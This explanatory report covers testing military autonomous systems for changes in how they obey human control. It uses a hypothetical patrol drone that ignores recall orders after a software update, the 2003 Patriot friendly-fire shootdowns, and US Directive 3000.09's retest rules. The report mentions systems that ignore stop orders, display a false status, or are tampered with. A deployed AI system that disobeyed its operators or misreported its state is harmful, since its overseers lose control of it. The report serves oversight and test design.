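# Testing military autonomous systems for unexpected changes in how they respond to human control

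## What is tested, and how control behaviour can change

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out part of a mission without a person controlling every step. Some carry no weapons, such as a drone that patrols a coast and sends back pictures. Others are what American policy calls autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once someone activates them. Armed forces test both kinds before fielding them. Many tests measure performance, such as how often the system finds its target or how long it runs before something breaks. Tests can also measure obedience, meaning whether the system stops when an operator tells it to and stays where its commander sent it. Approval depends on how the system behaved during those tests, but its behaviour can change afterwards.

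In a hypothetical case, a navy is buying a patrol drone that looks for smugglers' boats. Over several weeks, the navy's testers send the drone 300 recall orders, and each time it breaks off and flies home. The navy puts it into service. Some months later, the manufacturer ships a software update that helps the drone follow small boats in rough water. On a patrol the following week, the drone has a boat in view when its operator orders it home. It keeps following the boat, even after the operator repeats the order.

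Suppose a navy upgrades a drone's target tracker and leaves its recall software unchanged. Since its first version, the drone has read incoming orders only when its tracker has no firm hold on a target. The old tracker lost small boats every few seconds, so a recall order always got through in one of those gaps. The new tracker does not lose them, so a recall order sent while the drone is tracking a small boat no longer gets through.

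### Six things to check

From here on, control behaviour means how a system responds to the people entitled to command it. It has six parts.

1. The system stops when told, at every stage of a mission and even at the cost of the mission. A recall on the flight out is the easy case. A recall seconds before the drone identifies a boat that it has chased for an hour is a much better test.
2. It keeps to its assigned area, time, targets and tools. If the boat crosses the edge of the patrol area, the drone does not.
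3. It asks for input or hands back control when conditions leave those that its approval covers, such as fog thicker than anything in the trials.
4. It obeys only authorised people, and it handles conflicting orders as its instructions lay down. A ship's captain may order the drone home while headquarters on shore orders it to carry on, and somebody has to have settled beforehand whose order counts.
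5. It does what its orders prescribe for a lost link. When the radio goes dead the drone may have orders to circle, to fly home or to land, and it does the one its commander chose.
6. It reports its mode and state truthfully. If the operator's screen shows "returning" while the drone is still in pursuit, the operator has no reason to send a second recall.

Checking the other five items often depends on the sixth, truthful reporting, because operators and testers often learn from the system's own messages whether it complied. If a tester scores recalls by reading the drone's status line, without watching where the drone goes, the test of the first item assumes that the drone reports truthfully.

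An authority test is one whose pass mark concerns one of these six items. Passing it can lower the mission score. When the drone drops a chase because its operator recalled it, it passes an authority test but loses an interception. If testers count only interceptions, an update that makes the drone harder to recall will look like an improvement.

The Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI already include "governable", which has a similar aim, but testers can't pass or fail a system on that word alone. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that policy offices and engineers turn such principles into metrics that testers can assess. The six items are a reasonable first draft of those metrics for "governable".

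### The kinds of testing

Developmental testing happens during design. The developer, or someone working for the developer, looks for faults and checks that the system meets its specifications. Much of this work is called verification and validation. Engineers verify that they built what the specification describes, and validate that what it describes does the job. The drone could have passed verification with its quirk intact if the specification required it to obey recalls but did not address recalls during a firm track, an omission that validation was meant to catch.

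Independent testers carry out operational testing later. They have typical users operate the system in realistic conditions and judge whether it is fit for use. For AI-enabled and autonomous systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) directs them to assess effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. Most of this assessment concerns the mission, but the measures include how often a system performs unintended tasks and how quickly it responds to its users.

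Cyber tests show how a system behaves when someone attacks it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires cyber tests within operational testing to include representative users and a representative environment, which can include maintainers, network administrators and every other system that exchanges data with the one being tested. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*, reports that a manual on developmental testing, in force since February 2026, requires the department's components to plan and pay for cyber tests throughout a system's life, including for updates after deployment.

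In a legal weapons review, a state checks whether a new weapon, or a new way of using one, can be used lawfully. The reviewers rely on assumptions about how the weapon will behave, so a change in how it responds to human control can invalidate their legal conclusion as well as the engineering one.

Any of these may or may not include authority tests. Their timing also matters. In a 2023 report on AI in the US Air Force, the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, argued that testing has to continue throughout an AI system's life. Traditional testing has a developmental phase and an operational phase. A conventional weapon stays mostly the same after it is tested, but an AI system may have changed by the time anyone reads the test report.

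### Four routes of change

The most familiar way for a system's response to human control to change is through engineers editing its code or retraining its model on new data. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that an attempt to fix one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. They also cited evidence that some large systems, after many fixes, reach a stage at which the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Retraining adds a difficulty that hand-written code does not have. The Department of Defense warns its testers that several training runs on the same data can produce different models, so a drone retrained to gain a new skill may also change in ways that nobody intended. Even without retraining, a model may behave differently after engineers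 compress it to fit another computer. The department's directive on autonomous weapons has rules on what to retest after a change.

Some systems keep learning in service, adjusting themselves to the data they receive. Under the Pentagon's manual, testers characterise the behaviour that emerges as a system learns. An update with a version number gives people a reason to ask for new tests, but gradual learning does not. For example, a drone might become slightly slower to abandon a chase each week because long chases have earned it good feedback. Only post-fielding monitoring, the collection and checking of data on how a system behaves in service, would detect this change.

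Control behaviour can also change when the system stays the same but its surroundings change, such as when it meets a new climate, a new enemy, or a new partner system on the same network. CNAS (2025) found that groups of autonomous systems bring vulnerabilities that may be absent when testers try one system alone, and the National Academies asked for tests that account for cascading effects between AI systems that interact across weapons and command networks. The patrol drone, for example, might work with a planning program on shore that reissues every unfinished task once a minute. When the operator recalls the drone, it turns for home, but the program reissues the unfinished patrol and the drone turns back. The recall fails even though the drone and the program each passed their tests.

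Tampering is the fourth route. An intruder may alter the software, poison the data used to train the next model, or send forged orders. The attack can also come inside a legitimate update, through a component that a supplier bought from someone else. The cyber manual that Jamison describes gives more attention to supply chains partly for this reason. Tampering especially threatens truthful reporting, because an intruder who controls the drone has a reason to keep the status line looking normal.

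### A changed system, or a gap in the tests

When a drone ignores a recall, there are two possible explanations. The drone may have changed since an earlier version that would have returned, or it may have been liable to ignore that recall since its first day in service, but no tester ever sent one in that situation. The operator sees the same thing on the screen in both cases.

Engineers can often tell whether an update changed a system's response to a recall command by loading the earlier version, recreating the situation and sending the command again. CNAS (2024) lists rollback, the return to an earlier version, among the things that tests of military AI should cover, so a well-run programme ought to be able to do this. If the software's behaviour is partly random, engineers will have to repeat the comparison many times, because a single flight in which the old version obeys proves little.

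The update changed how the invented drone responds to a recall, but the underlying fault was already there. When the old version is chasing a small boat in rough water, it comes home if its operator recalls it, and the updated version does not. When the old version is following a large ferry on a calm day, its tracker never loses the ferry, and it ignores the recall too. The testers missed this because they had only recalled the drone from small boats. The fault was present when the navy accepted the drone, and the update spread it to the situations in which the navy uses the drone most.

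Which remedy will work depends on this distinction. Regression testing repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. If the testers had recalled the updated drone from small boats in rough water, as they had recalled the old one, they would have caught the failure before any patrol encountered it. Regression testing would not find the problem with the ferry, because the earlier tests never included one, so somebody would have to think of a new test.

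### What 300 passes prove

The navy had 300 clean recalls and felt safe. How safe it was entitled to feel is a matter of arithmetic.

Suppose that every recall has the same unknown chance $p$ of failing, and that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of $n$ passes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians set the 95% upper bound at the value of $p$ for which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

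$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use it when reporting series of more than 30 operations without a death or complication.

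For 300 recalls the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A drone that ignores 1% of recalls would still obey 300 in a row about one time in twenty ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$). The clean record is therefore compatible with 100 ignored recalls in 10,000, which is 200 recalls for each drone in a fleet of fifty. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the tests, and the true rate may well be far lower, even zero.

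A tighter bound requires many more tests. Showing that at most one recall in a thousand fails takes 3,000 recalls without a failure, and showing that at most one in ten thousand fails takes 30,000. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem on a larger scale. Human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, and *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on how to design self-driving cars for safety, cites 275 million miles of driving as the distance needed to show with 95% confidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

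Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They calculated that, for an observer who starts with no opinion, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure has a $t_0/(t+t_0)$ chance of surviving another $t$ hours. For this observer, a system that has run for 300 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 300. The standard they considered, from civil aviation, is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and they concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show that a program meets such a standard.

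A navy may not need anything like that. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. If one ignored recall in a thousand is tolerable, 3,000 trials are enough, and simulation can supply most of them if the simulated drone behaves like the real one. The rule of three therefore shows how many trials an authority test needs and isn't an argument against testing. Each of the six items needs its own trials, since three hundred recalls don't test how the drone responds to a lost link.

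The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly the same script 300 times on one clear afternoon, with one operator and one boat, they learn little more than they would from a handful of flights. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to include doubt about independence in the calculation and still get a conservative bound.

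### Why the count does not carry over

Every one of the 300 recalls was a trial of the old version. After the update it is tempting to reason that the new version is the old one with a better tracker, and so to keep the 300. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what that reasoning is worth. Say that the old version's failure rate is known exactly and call it $p_A$. An assessor is confident to degree $c$ that the new version is no worse. With nothing else to go on, the highest failure rate that the assessor could be obliged to expect of the new version is

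$$1-(1-p_A)\,c$$

If the old drone's failure rate is 1% and confidence in the update is 90%, the result is about 11%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% of doubt, because if the update did make things worse, nothing in the old record limits how much worse, and the new drone might ignore every recall. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic, and a few successful recalls with the new version shrink the figure quickly, because a drone that ignores every recall fails its first trial. But those recalls are new evidence about the new version, which the navy had hoped to do without. Even complete confidence in the update ($c = 1$) only brings the figure back down to the old 1%. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that assessors who use the old system's record as their starting belief about the new one get predictions that are too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better.

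A supplier's good record gives only limited assurance about its next update. Littlewood and Strigini found that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success next time at $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By this rule, after ten harmless updates in a row, the observer should put the chance that the eleventh is harmless at 11/12.

Discarding the old record would still be wasteful, because some of it can count as evidence after a change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated how far old evidence can stand in for new when the assessor has good but imperfect grounds to think that the change did no harm. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven through a winter without failure and now faces summer in the same city, where the assessor is 90% confident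 that summer is no harder. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios counted for as much as about 120 summer ones. More winter driving added little, because the assessor's prior beliefs limit the benefit. The example is also a favourable one, since the car's software stayed the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

An earlier study, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2020), treated a new version and a new city in the same way. It considered a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor who was 80% sure that the next version was even safer. The assessor needed much more driving with the new version to claim that it was a hundred times safer than human drivers.

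Regression tests count as new trials, so the navy's evidence about an updated version is limited to the recalls its testers fly with that version. If they repeat 30 of the 300 recalls after the update and see no failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on the new version's failure rate, based on those tests alone. Keeping the bound at 1% through monthly updates would take 3,600 recalls a year. The navy could reduce this testing by leaving the part that enforces obedience out of the updates. This is part of the appeal of runtime assurance, in which a simple, well-tested monitor takes over when the complex controller is about to break a set limit.

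### One kind of situation says little about another

Now suppose there was no update, but 290 of the 300 recalls came while the drone was searching and ten while it was chasing a boat. Searching and chasing are operating states, defined modes of the system, and different parts of the software may control the drone in each. For recalls during a search, the bound is still about 1%. For recalls during a chase, ten trials are too few for the shortcut, and the full formula gives a bound of 26%. A drone that ignores a quarter of recalls during a chase would still pass all ten trials about one time in eighteen. The overall figure of 1% holds only if recalls in service arrive in the same proportions as in the trials, but an operator is more likely to recall the drone during a chase that is going wrong than during a search that has found nothing.

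Engineers can test a bridge under a heavier load than it will ever carry and then trust it with lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini explained that this approach fails with software because programs tend to fail on specific, unobvious combinations of events, so there is no single stress to increase. A drone that responds to a recall command in a gale, under jamming and with a failing battery may still fail to respond to one on a calm day behind a ferry. They added that nobody knew how to compare the stress of different environments, so a reliability figure measured in one could not predict reliability in another.

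The rule of three does not apply to tampering, because it bounds the average failure rate over situations that arise by chance, and an attacker can choose the situation. If the drone ignores one recall in a hundred, always under the same circumstances, an enemy who learns those circumstances can make it ignore every recall that matters.

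## Patriot in 2003: a tested system that fired on friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. The Army fielded it in 1984 and had spent nearly two decades testing, exercising and upgrading it by the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In the first two weeks of that war, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The computer followed criteria set by programmers, and much of the trouble came from the conditions in which it was used: many friendly aircraft in the air, missing radio links, and a procedure that crews adopted during the war.

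### How a battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station on a truck, where two soldiers watch the screens. The radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF). The screen then shows a symbol for the computer's classification, such as aircraft, ballistic missile, or anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

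*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, nothing launches until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts the engagement. In either mode, the crew can prevent a launch by putting the launchers on standby, and can abort a missile in flight. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, criticises automatic mode as close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement once it is under way.

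Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is heavier and harder to identify, and the Army at first told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Its apparent success persuaded the Army to rely on it.

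In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and Kuwait to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, they had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

### The Tornado and the F-16

Late on 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both men aboard. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, although they could have been limited to those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending Tornado to meet them.

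An IFF reply would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and knew little about what else was flying.

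The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed and as they had been trained to do: react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's path changed. By the ministry's account, the crew themselves decided to launch, but they had almost nothing to base the decision on except the computer's symbol.

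On 24 March, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot believed that an enemy system was targeting him and fired an anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar and hurt nobody, according to the military statement in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* described the lock as preparation for a launch. But the battery never fired, so the incident is weak evidence about how Patriot responded to its crew.

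### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before Patriot fired on it. Some units therefore left automatic mode on but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but it could not fire a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier after a mission over Iraq. Near Karbala, a Patriot battery's screens showed a ballistic missile on course to hit the battery itself. The tactical director, the officer running the engagement from the battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, whose explanation is the most exact available, the director meant only to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had classified a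 track as one, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it could. The director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had been embedded with that battery, gives the same account from Army sources in *Blue On Blue* (2004). He writes that the order to bring up the launchers led to an automated launch of two missiles before the crew could check whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or of an aircraft. In the military's own summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The summary may be describing the order to bring up the launchers by its effect, since Hawley himself calls that order tantamount to an order to engage. Recordings cannot settle the matter because, according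 to Riggs, the battalion's data recorders were not working.

Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. In the military's summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistook White's aircraft for a missile, and each grew more confident because the others agreed. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. He says there was no missile, and that the Patriot interceptor, which switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight, searched for one and found the F/A-18. If interference caused the track at both batteries, their agreement was very weak evidence that the track was real.

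About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also showed White's flight leader as a ballistic missile. Riggs reported that the crew there had orders to launch, but they were further back and had more time, and they held fire while they examined the flight data.

### What earlier tests had found

According to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot tended to misclassify aircraft. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Software upgrades never fully fixed the problem, and operator training and battlefield procedures did not take it into account.

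CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites a 1996 Pentagon report of "very high 'fratricide' levels" (the military term for killing one's own side) in tests in the early 1990s. The military also confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, Patriots with simulated missiles would have shot down a formation of four F-16s if the missiles had been real. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

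The false missile tracks of 2003 may have been new. Soldiers in Kuwait told Riggs that they had seen nothing like them before deploying, and the manufacturer's trainer could not make the system reproduce them for practice. A battery in Jordan had encountered the problem before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

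The known faults stayed unfixed partly because other work took priority. Philip Coyle, who directed the Pentagon's operational testing from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that hitting the target came first and that preventing friendly fire did not get the same money or priority. Hawley adds that after 1991 the soldiers who used Patriot accepted the developers' lack of urgency. The developers kept looking for technical fixes, although it was the computer and its crew together that were unreliable.

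The Army made matters worse after 1991 by using less experienced crews and training them for less time. Crews drilled routines until they could do them quickly, and the Army let them keep believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The British inquiry noted that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. Automatic mode depends on an operator who knows when to overrule the computer, and this training gave operators little reason to overrule it. In Hawley's view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

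### Rare errors and millions of sightings

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units, and put the possible number of sightings in the millions. If every unit had seen every flight once, the total would be about 2.5 million. The Board pointed out that with so many sightings, even a very unlikely failure could kill somebody.

To see how this works, assume for illustration that Patriot mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million sightings, and that there are three million sightings. The expected number of mistakes is three, and the chance of at least one is

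$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-3} \approx 0.95$$

If testers had collected 10,000 sightings before the war (also an assumed number), they would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one such mistake. By the rule of three, they would have needed three million sightings without a mistake to show that the rate was no worse than one in a million.

The mix of traffic matters as well as the amount. The war had nine enemy ballistic missiles among those 41,000 flights, which the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft for each enemy missile. Suppose that one flight in 5,000 shows up on a screen as a missile. Over the war, that makes about eight false missiles alongside nine real ones, so a missile symbol would have only slightly better than even odds of being right. In a trial with 50 missiles and 50 aircraft, the same system would most likely make no mistakes, and the crew would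 conclude that they could trust the symbol.

This arithmetic shows how a well-tested system can still kill friendly pilots. But the Army has less of an excuse than this suggests, because Patriot's mistakes were common enough that its testers repeatedly saw friendly-fire errors. If a system makes one error in 10,000 sightings, testers with 10,000 sightings have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one.

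### Did the testing fail?

The better explanation for the Tornado shootdown is that testing found the fault and the institution did not act on it. Misclassification and poor IFF performance were both on record years before the war. Hawley had also warned in 1992, in a paper he did not publish at the time, that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode. The evidence for his foresight is his own account, including his recollection that a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything that happened.

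The case that testing failed is stronger for the F/A-18. If the soldiers in Kuwait were right that the false tracks were new, earlier tests had not included the conditions that produced them. The standby procedure was even newer, since units adopted it after the Tornado was shot down, at most eleven days before White's death. Under that procedure, an order to go to "ready" would make the system fire if automatic mode was on and a missile track was on the screen.

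The two explanations also overlap. Hawley describes American weapons development as a waterfall, in which most of the serious evaluation comes just before a deadline, when the design is nearly finished and there is little time or money to change it. A test held that late can find a fault that nobody is able to fix.

No account describes a Patriot ignoring an order to stop. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missile that hit White. Hawley thought this unfair, because he doubted that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18. The first item on the checklist, stopping when told, was therefore relevant only because people had too little time and information to give the order. The second item, keeping to assigned targets, failed outright, since both missiles that killed airmen came from units with no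 assigned role against aircraft. The third also failed, because nothing in automatic mode handed the decision back to a person when the sky filled with friendly aircraft. The sixth, truthful reporting of mode and state, matters most for the F/A-18, because the director had lost track of the mode that led to the accident.

In an authority test for this case, testers put a false missile track on the screens, with automatic mode on and the launchers on standby. The director then orders the launchers to ready, and the system fails if it launches an interceptor before someone consents.

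### What changed afterwards

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more of them, but the change had restricted an effective defence. Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

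The Army later found a less drastic remedy. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It does what the standby procedure was meant to do, without the ambiguous word "ready". The Army also added oversight to its chain of firing decisions, built incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

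Crews' expertise improved much less. The Defense Science Board had wanted operators to have more control and to train on confusing scenarios that included surprises. According to Hawley, by 2017 training was still not substantially longer, and the Army still moved soldiers on before they became truly proficient. He also reported that mistakes like those of 2003 kept occurring in operational tests of new Patriot software, mostly when a test departed from its script.

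## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons: what must be tested again after a change

After 2003, the US Army gave Patriot a new setting and new firing procedures. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), now contains the American rules on how much testing such changes need. It replaced a 2012 version. According to an official quoted in Breaking Defense (2023), the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

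Those requirements depend partly on who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon selects its own. The directive classes an autonomous weapon as operator-supervised if its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Patriot in automatic mode fits this description.

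### What testing must show

The directive requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" of three things:

- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures.
- It completes engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it ends the engagement or gets more input from an operator before continuing.
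- It is robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the harm they do.

The directive uses "failure" broadly to include coding errors, jamming, confusion between operator and machine, and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. It also requires safeguards against tampering and tests to check that the weapon can withstand a cyberattack. The table compares the directive's requirements with the six-item checklist for control behaviour.

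| Item | What the directive requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stops when told | Clear procedures for switching functions off; for operator-supervised weapons, the ability to end an engagement | A test that the weapon obeys at every stage of a mission |
| 2. Keeps to its area, time, targets and tools | Testing that engagements stay within the intended limits | Limits on what the weapon does between engagements |
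| 3. Asks for input or hands back control | Stopping, or getting operator input, when it cannot keep an engagement within its limits | Handing back control at other times, such as on the way to its area |
| 4. Obeys only authorised people | Resistance to interference by unauthorised parties | Conflicting orders from two authorised people |
| 5. Follows its lost-link orders | Poor communications count as a possible cause of failure | A test that the weapon does what its orders prescribe |
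| 6. Reports truthfully | An interface that gives "transparent feedback on system status" | A comparison of the display with what the weapon is doing |

The first row has the most serious gap. The general requirement that a weapon work as expected arguably covers obeying a stop order, and a careful tester would read the directive that way, but it does not state how many stop orders to send or when. Before fielding, senior officials must verify that operators have clear procedures for deactivating the weapon's functions. A well-labelled button would meet that requirement, but only trials can show whether the button works in the middle of an engagement.

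### What happens after a change

Once a weapon has been through its initial operational testing, the programme must collect data on it and test any further changes, under the direction of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This amounts to regression testing, although the directive's section on testing does not use the term. The directive does not define a critical safety feature. If a programme counts recall as one, it should test recall again after every update, but otherwise an update could pass without new recall tests.

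The tests must also identify any new operating states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which for an ordinary weapon means modes such as patrol or engage. The state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. When an update adds or revises a state, testers must study how the system behaves in it. The whole system may need another operational test if the matrix changes. The director decides how far both requirements apply.

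### Five states and twenty transitions

Suppose the navy arms its patrol drone, and the drone's software has five states: standby, patrol, track, engage and return. The drone could in principle move from each state to any of the other four, so there are $5 \times 4 = 20$ possible transitions, of which the designers allow nine.

| From | To standby | To patrol | To track | To engage | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
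| **Standby** | | yes | no | no | no |
| **Patrol** | no | | yes | no | yes |
| **Track** | no | yes | | yes | yes |
| **Engage** | no | no | yes | | yes |
| **Return** | yes | no | no | no | |

Testers check that each of the nine allowed transitions happens when it should, including the three used for a recall, from patrol, track or engage to return. They also try to trigger the eleven forbidden transitions, because a drone that can jump from standby to engage is dangerous even if it never did so in ordinary trials. A table like this, with a "ready" state added, would have helped the Patriot crews of 2003 by showing that in automatic mode the system could go from ready to firing without anyone's consent.

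Now an update adds a sixth state, shadow, in which the drone follows a boat at a distance. The drone could enter shadow from any of the five old states and leave it for any of them, which adds ten transitions for a total of $6 \times 5 = 30$. By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate of each new transition at 1% takes 300 trials without a failure. Testing all ten takes 3,000 trials, not including tests of how the drone behaves while it is shadowing.

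Testing the ten new transitions one at a time may not be enough, because transitions combine into routes. If every transition were possible, a drone with five states could get from patrol to engage by 16 different routes without visiting any state twice, and a drone with six states could do so by 65. Suppose the old software made an operator confirm the target on the step from track to engage. If the update allows a step from shadow to engage, the drone can now attack a boat without that confirmation. Each transition works as its designers specified, and the fault appears only when testers run a whole mission. This is a good reason for the directive to provide for another test of the whole system.

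### Software without a list of modes

This method suits software whose engineers wrote down its modes, because they can compare the lists from before and after an update to see where new tests are needed. It can still miss a fault. The tracker update that made the patrol drone ignore recalls added no state and removed no transition. The drone could still go from tracking to returning when its tracker lost the boat, but this happened much less often. A table showing only whether each transition was possible would have looked the same before and after the update. Testers would have caught the fault only if they had treated tracking as a revised state and repeated their recall tests in it.

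A learned controller may have no modes to list. A neural network uses many internal numbers to turn sensor readings into steering commands, and none of them need correspond to "track" or "return". Under the directive's definition, these numbers together form a vector that reflects the system's status, so each combination of them is an operating state. A very small network with 100 internal units, each either on or off, would have $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, and about $10^{60}$ possible transitions. Retraining adjusts numbers throughout the network, so on this reading nearly every state is revised and everything needs testing again. On a looser reading, the network is always in one state, flying, and the matrix never changes however often engineers retrain the network. Testers can't use either reading to decide where to look.

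Engineers can deal with this in at least two ways. They can put the learned part inside hand-written modes. For example, a learned tracker works within the track state, while ordinary code decides whether the drone may move to engage, and the table still describes that outer program. They can also define states by what an observer can see. Testers might define a chase as any time the drone is within 500 metres of a boat and closing, send recalls during chases, and compare how often the old and new versions turn away within five seconds. The directive requires neither method, but it does require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which would be a reason to try the second.

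For systems that use AI, tests must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. This is sensible because a programme needs to be able to fix faults found in service, but each fix is a change that also needs testing. A programme that gets better at reprogramming will produce more versions and need more test capacity.

A system that learns while in use can change without an update to trigger these rules. For that case, and for changes in the weapon's surroundings, the directive requires the military service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. The stated purpose is to prevent unintended engagements and interference by unauthorised parties. A drone that takes a little longer each week to obey a recall, but attacks nothing it shouldn't, could fall outside that purpose.

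### When a modified weapon needs a new senior review

Apart from a few exempt categories, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

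The largest exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target equipment and not people. Patriot's use against ballistic missiles seems to qualify. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing rules.

A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the original. The difference must be large enough that the new version falls outside what the officials approved. The directive does not define "substantially", so whether a change requires new approvals depends largely on how broadly the officials worded the first approval.

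The directive also does not specify who decides whether a change is substantial. The weapon's owner, usually one of the military services, has to submit the weapon when a review is due, so in practice the owner makes the first judgment. A working group of policy, legal, technical and testing officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when the owner requests it. Acquisition rules must require a written determination when a weapon falls into an exempt category, but the directive has no matching requirement for an owner who decides that an update is not substantial.

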